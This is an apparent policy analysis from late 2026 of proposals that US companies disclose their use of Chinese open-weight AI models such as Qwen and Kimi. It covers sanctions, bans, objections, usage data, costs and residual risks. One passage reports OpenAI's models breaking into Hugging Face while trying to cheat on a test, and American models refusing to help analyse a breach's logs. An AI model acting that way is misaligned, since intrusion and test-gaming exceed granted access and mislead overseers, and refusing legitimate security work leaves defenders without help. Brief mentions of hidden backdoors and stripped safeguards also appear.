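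Chinese companies can also get around a listing by renting computing power in other countries, and some have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. A Commerce Department rule would extend restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company, but the administration has already bargained over it, suspending it until November 2026 as part of the trade truce.

Blocking sanctions would affect American users much more. A company that had built a product on Kimi would have to ask its lawyers whether it could keep running its own copy, and it might lose access to updates.

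The main objection is that China could retaliate. It has already used export controls on critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. A sanctions order before the truce expires on 10 January would put the US supply of heavy rare earths at risk to punish distillation, which American developers are already trying to block. Supporters reply that blocking accounts has not worked, because Chinese developers lose almost nothing when Anthropic catches them. The administration does not appear to have sanctioned any of the six companies over distillation.

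### A general ban

A general ban would presumably stop American companies from using Chinese models, wherever the models ran. It would address Montgomery's complaint, since a company could no longer trade security for a lower price. No named official appears to have publicly argued for a ban, and the House chairmen's recommendations, as Smalley lists them, fall well short of one.

In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department nevertheless circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked them. Axios reported this a year later, according to *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

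The idea came back in July 2026. On 8 July, Cooper (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI. The following week Moonshot released Kimi K3, which soon led a public ranking of models for building web pages, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. The ranking covers only one kind of task, so it doesn't show that K3 is better overall. But Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and officials could no longer count on that gap.

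On 20 July, Axios reported that K3 had revived efforts to impose what would amount to a ban. It also reported that some opponents of regulation, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the administration, and that national security hawks had become more vocal.

No ban had followed by November. Nobody in the administration has said why on the record, but the two concerns in the Reuters story, about industry and Beijing, explain much of it. If personnel had been the main obstacle, the departures that Axios described should have removed it.

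Enforcement would also have been difficult. Sputnik quoted Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, making this point and saying that American companies benefit from the models. Zhou has an obvious side in the dispute but is probably right about enforcement. A company that had kept quiet about using Qwen or Kimi could keep running its downloaded copy and might not be caught, so a ban would mainly bind companies that had spoken openly about using the models.

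Beijing may itself limit access to Chinese models. In October it proposed restrictions on exports of certain advanced AI models, according to Chan. If those restrictions covered future versions of Kimi or Qwen, American companies could lose access to the newest Chinese models without any action by Washington.

### Official warnings and American models

The government could also try to influence companies' choices without restricting them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Congress advanced on 1 September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026). It doesn't appear to have become law. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

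A good official warning could name a version of Qwen, describe a fault and explain when it appears. The chairmen's proposal to test Chinese models systematically would help supply that information.

If Montgomery is right, though, companies would ignore a warning as readily as they ignore other security concerns. They might also doubt it, because the bill would have the government promote American competitors of the models it was warning about. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, already describes the bill as a way of turning technology into a geopolitical battleground. Officials could answer that suspicion by publishing their test methods and testing American models the same way.

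Building a better American alternative has the widest support. On 20 November the chairmen asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post. In September, Bessent told Congress that more American open models were key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

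An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published asks for wider access to computing power and for shared training materials. The Manhattan Institute proposes a legal safe harbour to protect developers of American open-weight models from some liability.

This approach fits Montgomery's description of companies better than any warning would, and it requires no enforcement. But although Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines already offer open-weight models, the chairmen still find that no American model competes with Chinese ones on both price and performance. Federal computing power might narrow the gap, but this would take time and public money, and companies would keep using Qwen and Kimi in the meantime.

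American open models would also do little to stop attackers. The chairmen warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, because its weights are public. The same is presumably true of an equally capable American open model. The letter that Microsoft published argues that openness lets more researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. That helps defenders, but it can't restore the safeguards on a copy that an attacker has already altered.

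On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. The group said that companies across the economy were already benefiting from lower AI costs.

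## The case against a disclosure rule

Almost nobody has publicly argued against the disclosure rule itself. Airbnb defended its own practice to Reuters without opposing the plan, and the Chinese embassy objected in general terms. Most of the other arguments date from four months before the Reuters story, in July, when American companies were trying to prevent a ban. Those arguments apply only partly to a disclosure rule, because a start-up that fears losing Qwen may not much mind admitting that it uses it.

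### A label without a finding of harm

Most American companies may lawfully use Qwen or Kimi. If the government made them post a notice saying so, readers would reasonably assume that the government had found something wrong with the models. Companies would have to post the notice because the developer is Chinese, whether or not the model has a fault, so it would cast the same suspicion on careful and careless users.

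A notice would treat users like Hugging Face unfairly. When Hugging Face investigated a recent breach of its systems, the American models it tried blocked parts of the analysis because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. It used an open Chinese model on its own infrastructure instead. The intruders were apparently American models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a test. A broad rule might make Hugging Face post a notice that it had used a Chinese model, and readers would not learn why.

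Supporters of disclosure can reply that many disclosure rules cover lawful things. Food makers list ingredients that are safe for most people, and publicly traded companies report risks that may never materialise. If buyers had to wait for proof of harm, they would learn what they had bought too late to avoid it. Hugging Face could also explain in its notice what it had used the model for.

The comparison does not suit officials who want to discourage the models, though. An ingredients list is useful even if nobody changes the recipe.

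### Where the model runs

Airbnb defends its use of Chinese models by pointing to who hosts them. In a statement carried by AsiaOne, the company said it uses "only a limited number of China-origin models", all of them open-source, and runs them through approved American providers that keep its data and operations "separate and protected". If that is right, knowing the developer's nationality would not help guests work out who can read their messages.

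Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues more generally that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, according to Semafor. A rule based only on a model's origin would treat Airbnb like a company that sends every customer's message to Alibaba. It would also ignore a company that sends those messages to a careless American host.

Airbnb does not rely on the hosting argument alone. It began its statement by saying that its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on American models, which would hardly matter if only hosting counted. It gave no figure for "overwhelmingly", and Chesky had earlier said that the customer service agent relied "a lot" on Qwen. Both statements can be true if the agent is a small part of Airbnb's AI use. But a guest using the agent has more reason to care about the models behind it than about the company-wide average.

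Moolenaar replies that American hosting protects the data but does not change the model. The importance of this point depends on the results of tests on US-hosted models. Either way, a notice that named both the host and the developer would answer much of the objection.

### From labels to control

David Friedberg, an investor and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, has argued on the show that labelling open models leads towards control over what people may run. To enforce a disclosure rule, the government would need a list of the models that count as Chinese and a way to check which models companies run. Both would be just as useful for enforcing a ban, and after a year of compulsory notices, officials would also know which companies had been using Chinese models.

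Some supporters of disclosure want to go further. Moolenaar calls disclosure a step. In a letter, the office of Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, recommends extending existing federal prohibitions on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and barring all government contractors from using them. According to an Axios report quoted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the White House had also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

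Labels have led to bans before. American food makers had to start listing trans fats in 2006, and in 2015 the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the main source of trans fats in food. But regulators had strong evidence by then that trans fats cause heart disease, so the example should worry people only if they expect a ban on Chinese models without comparable evidence.

The best reply is that governments can ban things without requiring disclosure first, as DHS did when it ordered DeepSeek out of federal systems. A disclosure rule might make a wider ban less likely, since the officials in the Reuters story were looking for something milder. The plan as reported would also apply only to companies, so a hobbyist could still run Kimi at home without disclosing it.

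Friedberg's argument is a political prediction, and there is little evidence for or against it. It is stronger against a confidential government register than against a rule requiring a line on a website, because a register listing every model a company runs would make a later ban much easier to enforce. This is a problem for anyone who prefers a register because it spares companies public embarrassment.

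### Dean Ball's prediction

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, posted six observations about it on X, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. He thought the model was very good and doubted that distillation could explain its performance. His fifth observation was about what Washington would do.

Ball guessed that the administration would conclude that its best strategy was to "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Every agency could issue "soft law" (non-binding guidance) that spread "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), so no ban would be needed. For example, the Federal Reserve could publish a bulletin saying that Chinese models may contain backdoors, or hidden means of access. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote, as long as regulated companies backed off. But he thought that if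 the government went too far and frightened the big cloud companies out of hosting Chinese models, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers".

Will Manidis, a technology entrepreneur, called this hidden protectionism. Ball replied that he had made a prediction, not a recommendation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also attacked the idea, calling the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026). Sacks added that several federal agencies had already blocked Chinese AI without much justification. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Department of War, called Ball the "supreme village idiot" for AI.

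The wording of the post mostly supports Ball. He wrote "I would guess" and "I'd assume they will do some version of this". But he also described a "happy middle ground" and explained how to avoid overshooting it, which helps explain why people read the post as advice. His job at OpenAI encouraged that reading, because the company sells closed models that compete with Kimi.

The prediction has held up fairly well. Within days, according to The AI Daily Brief's summary, Axios reported that one source thought the government needed only enough regulatory doubt to scare off regulated firms. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office had already considered an advisory on Chinese AI developers the year before, according to the Axios report in Interconnects, and it would in practice have discouraged American companies from using their models. The disclosure plan would likewise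 rely on companies' caution rather than a ban.

Unlike Ball's imaginary bulletin, which could frighten a bank even if the evidence for backdoors was thin, a notice saying "we use Qwen" would state a fact the company already knew. Supporters can fairly say that such a notice is not FUD. Some customers would still suspect backdoors unless the government published test results alongside the rule.

### Who would gain

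The protectionism objection does not depend on what Ball meant. If a notice makes companies drop Chinese models, some will buy American ones instead, and the leading American models are closed and cost more.

Start-ups made this argument in July, when the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. The companies warned that a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They asked instead for targeted safeguards and continued access to "open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*.

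Price matters so much, according to the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, because a start-up that sells a product built on AI pays for the model every time a customer uses the product. If the start-up keeps 80 cents of each dollar of revenue after such costs, it can spend that on engineers and salespeople. Many AI start-ups now keep only about 45 cents. Moving from Qwen to an expensive closed model would push a company towards the lower figure.

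A notice would have this effect only if customers reacted to it. Airbnb's guests might not, but a start-up selling software to banks could lose a contract because one cautious purchasing manager saw the word "Chinese". So the rule could well do more damage to little-known companies than to Airbnb.

Foundation Capital, which invests in start-ups that need cheap models, writes that "everyone in this fight is self-interested." The companies that signed the industry letter in favour of open weights also have a commercial interest. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Nvidia sells chips whichever model runs on them, while Microsoft and Amazon, which signed later, rent out computing power.

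By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included DoorDash, which uses Kimi, and SpaceX, whose Cursor subsidiary built a product on Kimi. Airbnb did not sign. The letter opposes "premature restrictions" on open models but does not mention China or disclosure, so some signatories may not object to a notice.

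The American developers of closed models stand to gain most from fewer Chinese competitors, but none of them has openly asked for that. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says, "Who's leading the other side? Nobody's admitted to it." OpenAI and Google both signed the letter a day after it came out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but had not directly opposed a ban, according to Fortune (2026). He is also a leading Trump donor who has given $26 million to the president's super PAC. Foundation Capital gives little weight to OpenAI's signature because, it says, OpenAI has reportedly lobbied alongside Anthropic against Chinese open models.

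Anthropic did not sign, but it said in its own July statement that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It said that stopping American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because people seeking those are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This strengthens the protectionism objection because Anthropic would benefit from the protection. The same reasoning applies to a disclosure notice, since attackers would not post one.

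Anthropic does want limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Foundation Capital thinks these measures come close to a ban in practice. That seems too strong, at least for models that pass the tests, but a Chinese developer might well refuse to have its models tested.

Supporters of disclosure have two replies to the charge of protectionism. The first is that China broke the rules of fair competition first. They say Beijing helps Chinese developers give models away at a loss until their American rivals give up, after which the Chinese developers raise prices, a practice known as dumping. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, asked whether the same logic would make the free operating system Linux a case of dumping. The investor Haseeb Qureshi disagreed with Ball's recommendation but still thought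 people should take the state-backed losses seriously, according to The AI Daily Brief.

As with lock-in, the danger lies mostly in future models, because American developers might stop making open models if they cannot compete with free Chinese ones. Ball had made the related point that open-weight models deter investment in AI. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, agrees that they cut closed developers' profits and so slow their spending, but he thinks society gains overall because more businesses can afford AI and power is less concentrated in a few developers. Even if the dumping charge is right, a notice is an odd remedy, because governments usually respond to dumping with a tariff, which raises the price.

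Cotton makes the other reply. He wants the government to support American open models as well as restrict Chinese ones, and argues that a ban on contractors' use would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". If those alternatives were good and cheap, start-ups could give up Qwen without having to buy from OpenAI or Anthropic. This is still protectionism, but of a more open kind, and it would protect different companies. The American models would have to come before the disclosure rule, though, because a start-up that loses customers over a notice this winter cannot wait until next year for a competitive one.

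### The Chinese embassy's objection

The Chinese embassy told Reuters that politicising trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests", and that China would "resolutely safeguard" its companies' lawful rights. The embassy speaks for a government that promotes these models, but it has a point, because the plan would cover one country's products whether or not they were faulty. Products from Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, would presumably not be covered.

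Supporters could answer that origin labels are an ordinary part of trade. American shops sell many clothes marked "Made in China", and few people regard the label as hostile. They could add that Beijing has made open models state policy. In July Xi endorsed open-source AI as an approach to global governance, and China's foreign ministry signed up 29 countries to a new AI cooperation body, according to The AI Daily Brief. American officials have good reason to want to know where a model comes from if a rival government is promoting it for political ends.

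The comparison with clothes also shows what is unusual about the plan. A shirt from Vietnam has to carry a label too.

### Rules that would meet some of the objections

A narrower rule could cover only sensitive uses, such as coding tools that can read a customer's source code, software that helps decide who gets a loan, or systems that control a power grid. It would exempt many start-ups, and probably Hugging Face's investigation. It would also be closer to the targeted safeguards the Little Tech Association asked for, although the association did not propose a notice. Airbnb's help chat would be a borderline case, since it mostly answers simple questions but may handle guests' names and addresses.

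Limiting the rule in this way would do little to address the embassy's complaint or concerns about protectionism. A bank's supplier would still have to disclose that it uses Qwen, but not that it uses an OpenAI model, so OpenAI would keep its advantage in the most valuable markets.

A rule that covered models of every origin would deal with both complaints. Companies would name every model behind a product and say where it runs. Airbnb would list Qwen beside OpenAI's models, so guests worried about either Chinese AI or OpenAI could see that Airbnb uses it.

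The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, gives this approach some support. It opposes restrictions on Chinese models and expects start-ups to bear most of their cost. Yet in *Openness Made All of This Possible*, it says that "labeling, evaluating, and understanding open models" is much better for security than trying to exclude them. This doesn't amount to endorsing compulsory notices on company websites, but it shows that a strong supporter of open models can still want labels. Anthropic likewise wants safety tests to apply to open and closed models from any country. A notice could link to the results, and customers would learn far more from those than from the developer's nationality.

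The drawback is that every company that uses AI in its products would have to comply, including those that have never used a Chinese model, and the administration dislikes regulating AI. Companies that switch between several models would have to keep their lists up to date, and some would consider the list a trade secret. A rule that combined the two changes, covering models of every origin but only in sensitive uses, would limit the burden and address more of the objections than either change alone.

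A rule that also covered American models would suit the officials in the Reuters story much less, because a list that names Qwen beside three American models carries little stigma. Supporters who mainly want to inform customers would lose very little by accepting such a rule. If they rejected it for reasons other than cost, it would be fair to suspect that they wanted the stigma.

Some objections would remain however the rule was redesigned. Friedberg's might grow stronger if the rule covered every model, because the government would learn more about what companies run. Companies could still argue that the constitution protects them from having to make such statements. Lambert's question of what counts as a Chinese model would matter less, but companies would still have to find out which base models their suppliers had used.

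## How much American companies rely on Chinese models

Many American companies use Chinese models, some of them in daily operations, but Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate what American businesses buy. DoorDash estimates that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Both sides of the argument assume heavier reliance than the evidence supports. The House chairmen warn of dependence, and the start-ups that wrote to Trump in July said that a ban would kill hundreds of them. Nobody knows what share of American business depends on Chinese models, because no available figure measures it.

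### What the usage figures count

The most quoted figures come from the gateway OpenRouter, which ranks models by the tokens they process, including both customers' prompts and the models' replies. Chinese models held the top three places in October, according to the Reuters story that ChinaTechNews.com reprinted. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the platform's total at 188 trillion tokens for the week to 25 October. Among the nine most-used models, the Chinese ones processed 93.5 trillion tokens and the American ones 22.5 trillion. Those Chinese models therefore handled about half of OpenRouter's total traffic and about four-fifths of the top nine's.

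Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter has risen very fast. A year ago the platform handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one of its top nine models was Chinese. In the week to 22 November 2026 it handled 210 trillion, and six of the top nine were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A single DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion of those tokens, nearly a third of the total.

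But OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* notes that its figures describe traffic through its own platform, "not the whole market". They exclude requests sent directly to a developer's API and those handled by companies that run Qwen on their own servers, as Thomson Reuters does. The missing traffic is large. Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is about 280 trillion a week, or 1.5 times what OpenRouter handled in late October.

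OpenRouter's figures could also overstate American reliance. Its customers are all over the world, and the rankings do not show American customers separately. People who use a gateway to compare models also probably care more than most about finding a cheap one.

Token counts are also a poor guide to spending. Yicai Global noted that American models clearly lead in spending by OpenRouter's customers. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 receives the largest share of spending on sorting requests into categories, and only one Chinese model makes the list. The token rankings also include free versions, which developers can try without coming to depend on them. A free version of MiniMax's M3 ranked sixth in early September.

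The weekly totals also vary sharply. In the week to 11 October, Chinese models' tokens rose by 51 per cent while the platform's total rose by less than 4 per cent, according to figures in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). Part of the rise may have come from more Chinese models entering the group that the count covers, and American companies' reliance on Chinese models certainly did not grow by half in a week.

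The House report used downloads instead, putting Chinese models at 41 per cent of the past year's total from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* cites the same figure from Hugging Face for the year to February 2026, with American models at 36.5 per cent. If the chairmen took their figure from Hugging Face, it was nine months old when they published it.

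Other counts of Hugging Face downloads give very different shares. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that China accounts for 44.2 per cent of downloads of popular new models and the United States for 27.9 per cent. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports that Stanford researchers found shares of 17.1 per cent for Chinese developers and 15.8 per cent for American ones in the year to August 2025. China leads in all three counts, by between about one and sixteen percentage points.

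None of these figures measures use. A company might download Qwen once and run it for millions of customers, while a student might download ten models and soon delete them all. The downloads come from all over the world, so they are weak evidence about the United States in particular. The figures also exclude closed models, which can't be downloaded. A country's models could therefore account for 41 per cent of open-model downloads but only a tiny share of the AI that businesses use.

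Spending data from Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software, come closer to measuring American business. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1 per cent of the Ramp customers that spent money on AI in July paid for a platform that runs open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Anthropic's market share on Ramp's index was 43.5 per cent and OpenAI's was 39.7 per cent. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

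Even the 6.1 per cent does not measure how many companies use Chinese models. Some of those customers may use only American open models. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese models also reach American companies through Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud services. The figure will miss some of these companies, because a payment to Amazon need not reveal which model the customer ran. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses.

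There appears to be no representative survey of whether American companies use Chinese models, what they use them for, and how long they would need to replace them. Even a good survey would undercount the companies that use them, because some would answer "no" without knowing which models their suppliers' products are built on.

### What is known about individual users

The House investigation produced much better evidence about a few companies. IANS reports that Airbnb told the committees it runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

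These are routine operations rather than experiments. There are three times as many summaries as exchanges with the assistant, and a Chinese model may summarise a guest's phone call even if the guest never opens the help chat. Some of the 80,000 exchanges may not depend on Qwen, because the assistant has also used OpenAI's models. Airbnb has not published a total to compare these numbers with.

DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash defined this as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each family. That threshold excludes a quick trial on a laptop, but it is low for a company of DoorDash's size. At the minimum, 25 families would have cost $125,000 in total. The true figure may be far higher,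 but the count of 25 is evidence of how widely DoorDash has tried Chinese models and little evidence of how much of its work they do.

The three companies used Chinese models for purposes including customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley. Congress chose these companies because their use of the models had already attracted attention, so they are not a representative sample of American businesses.

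Thomson Reuters has gone further than DoorDash in at least one respect, by putting a model built on a Chinese one at the centre of a professional product. It adapted Qwen to make Snowdon, then built Thomson-1 on Snowdon. Nolan reported in August that Thomson-1 would take over document-review tasks that had run on Anthropic's Claude. Harvey, a legal technology company backed by OpenAI, likewise built its new model, Tenet, on Kimi K3. It had previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

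Although these are only two cases, they matter because of the kind of company involved. Law firms and their suppliers handle confidential documents, so they seem less likely than most companies to choose a model just because it is the cheapest.

The federal government has also used an Alibaba model, on the website where people search proposed regulations. The FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology, Reuters noted. Searching public documents is one of the least harmful uses of such a model, and switching the tool to another model would probably be easy.

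### Why companies choose them

Companies give three main reasons for using Chinese open-weight models: price, control and good enough performance. As Nolan points out, control includes more assurance that nobody will use a company's data to train a competing product. For a company such as Thomson Reuters, whose business depends on its documents, that assurance could matter more than a low price.

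Open models now perform nearly as well as closed ones on ordinary work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. The best closed models could handle longer tasks, but either kind could do work that would take a person less than eight hours, such as answering a guest whose door code has failed. Retraining can also put an open model ahead in a specialist field. Harvey's Tenet, a retrained open model, outperformed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

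Many customers do not want to pay for the best model. Fable 5 accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses on Ramp's index bought from Anthropic. Kharazian argued that the model had reached the market's limit, because businesses would not pay extra when a cheaper one was good enough.

To illustrate the price difference, suppose a company has an assistant as busy as Airbnb's, with 80,000 exchanges a day, and each exchange uses 2,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. These token counts are assumptions, but reasonable ones for a short help chat with instructions and booking details attached. Over 30 days, the assistant would use 6 billion input tokens and 1.2 billion output tokens.

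The Chinese option in this example is GLM-5.3-Flash from Z.AI. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, includes the GLM family among open-weight models. GLM-5.3-Flash launched in August at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The American open-weight option is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. On 3 December, Amazon's cloud service charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for it, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). For the closed models, Nolan gave rounded August prices of about $10 per million tokens for Fable 5 and $5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The example applies the closed-model prices to both input and output, which probably understates the bill because developers usually charge more for output.

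| Model | Type | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Chinese open-weight family | $0.15 / $0.50 | $1,500 |
| Ergo | American open-weight | $1.00 / $3.00 | $9,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | American closed | about $5 | about $36,000 |
| Fable 5 | American closed | about $10 | about $72,000 |

The Chinese model costs about a twenty-fourth as much as Sol, but the saving is only about $414,000 a year, which a company of Airbnb's size could easily give up. Price matters much more to a start-up, or to a company whose coding tools use a hundred times as many tokens. At that volume, the monthly bill would be $150,000 with GLM-5.3-Flash and $3.6 million with Sol.

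The four models differ in capability, and a company that needs only a cheap, simple model would not normally consider Fable 5. Z.AI's price is for its own API, so a company that insisted on American servers would pay whatever its American host charged. The prices for the closed models are for August's versions, which newer ones have since overtaken.

American developers have responded by cutting prices. In August, OpenAI announced price cuts of 80 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). By early September, Luna's usage had risen by 66 per cent, and it was the second most-used model on OpenRouter. The timing suggests that some price-conscious customers will use an American model once it is cheap enough. The price cuts also mean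 that American companies benefit from Chinese competition even if they never run a Chinese model.

### How hard it would be to leave

A company can use a model heavily without depending on it if it can easily switch to another. A better measure of dependence is what the company would have to do if it could no longer use Qwen or Kimi, and how long that would take.

Replacing a Chinese model takes very little work for simple uses. The company connects its software to another model, adjusts the instructions and checks the answers. DoorDash's estimate of up to six months was for an exception, a model embedded in a larger system, where other software presumably relies on the model answering in a particular way.

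Customised models are harder to replace, because the further training does not carry over to another model. To switch from Qwen to Ergo, Airbnb would have to train the new model and test it on old support cases to check that it handled refund disputes, for example, no worse than before. But a company that has kept its training examples and tests can reuse them.

Harvey's experience suggests that the training itself can be quick. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and Harvey had announced a model built on them by 27 August. Unless Harvey had early access, it went from customising closed American models to building on a Chinese one in about a month. Thomson Reuters also moved document review from Claude to its own model. Both companies switched towards Chinese models. The technical work would not prevent a move the other way, but they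 might not find an American model they liked as much.

A change of licence would probably raise costs before it forced anyone to stop using the models. Some new Chinese licences already make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. In August, Moonshot was also seeking up to 30 per cent of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from hosting K3, though Nolan noted that talks were at an early stage. A host that gave up 30 per cent would have to raise its price by about 43 per cent to keep the same income. Even then, a model that had cost a tenth as much as a closed one would still be far cheaper.

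Beijing could do more damage by stopping developers from publishing new weights. It proposed export restrictions on some advanced models in October, but Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. American companies therefore had no immediate shortage of new Chinese models, though they would be unwise to assume the supply will last.

If it did stop, the copies Americans already have would keep working. In this respect an open-weight model is safer than a closed one, which the developer can withdraw or the developer's government can restrict. When the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5 on national security grounds, foreign customers had no copy of their own to run.

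But the company would lose the next version, which is a serious loss in AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long it had been since a closed model first matched each open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. The gap grew because the model stayed the same as time passed. A company stuck with it for two years would be using a very old model by the standards of the field.

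The company would also stop receiving fixes from Moonshot. If somebody found a way to make the model leak private information, the company or its host would have to fix the problem without Moonshot's help. Cloud providers might eventually stop offering the old model, leaving customers to run it themselves. None of this would be urgent for an assistant that answers questions about door codes, but a coding tool competing with products built on newer models might lose its customers within months.

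### American alternatives in December 2026

According to Bot Mutiny, when the chairmen published their report, the top American open-weight model was tenth in the independent ranking they used, behind six Chinese models. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases begins with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, but all four of its 2026 entries are Chinese.

Ergo came out eleven days after the House report and narrowed the gap. On 3 December, Raschka compared models on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323. Ergo matched a level that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier, and was about three months behind Kimi. That is close enough for many companies, particularly those that would otherwise use an older version of Qwen.

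Ergo does especially well on coding. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it scored 74.2 against 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Amazon (2026). Both beat Opus 5.5, which scored 71.3. The other American open models scored lower, with Meta's Muse Spark Open at 56.6 and Reflection AI's Beam at 42.0. Ergo beat Kimi by 65.4 to 58.6 on a set of tasks that Amazon had kept out of Ergo's training. But Amazon drew those tasks from its own businesses, so Ergo may do better on them than it would on another company's work. Kimi scored much higher than Ergo on a test of scientific tasks, by 35.7 to 21.3.

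The chairmen's finding that no American open model competes on both price and performance therefore already needs qualifying. Ergo gives a company such as DoorDash a serious American option for coding, and nine providers were offering it within two days of its release. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) notes some licence trade-offs, so a company would want its lawyers to read the terms before its engineers retrain the model.

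Among cheap models, Chinese ones still have a large price advantage. In the worked example, Ergo costs more than six times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash, and a business that only wants to sort messages or summarise calls may not need Ergo's extra ability. A free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was eighth on OpenRouter in early September, so an American open model can attract users when it costs them nothing. Public funding might help produce a cheap American model that companies would pay for. Until then, companies with the simplest tasks have the least commercial reason to stop using Chinese models, even though they could switch most easily.

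## What risk remains when a Chinese model runs on American servers

Running a Chinese model on American servers keeps customers' messages from its developer, but any political slant, security weakness or hidden behaviour in the model's weights remains. Airbnb's defence therefore addresses only one of several risks, and the others vary widely from model to model.

In *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS, Remler (2026) argues that American hosting is not enough. He accepts that a local copy sends no data to China and that the developer cannot tamper with its answers. But he argues that a local copy of DeepSeek still carries the Chinese Communist Party's ideology and remains unusually easy for attackers to manipulate. He adds that code written at a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor, so the line between harmless and sensitive uses is unstable.

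How large the remaining risks are, and whether American models share them, depends on the risk and on how the company uses the model.

| Risk | Chinese developer's API | Copy run by an American company | Product bought from a vendor | What a public notice would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data reaches the developer | Yes | No, unless other software sends it | Depends on where the vendor runs the model | A lot, if it names the host |
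| Political slant in answers | Yes, in the models tested | Yes, unless retraining removes it | Same as for the underlying model | Something, where answers touch on politics |
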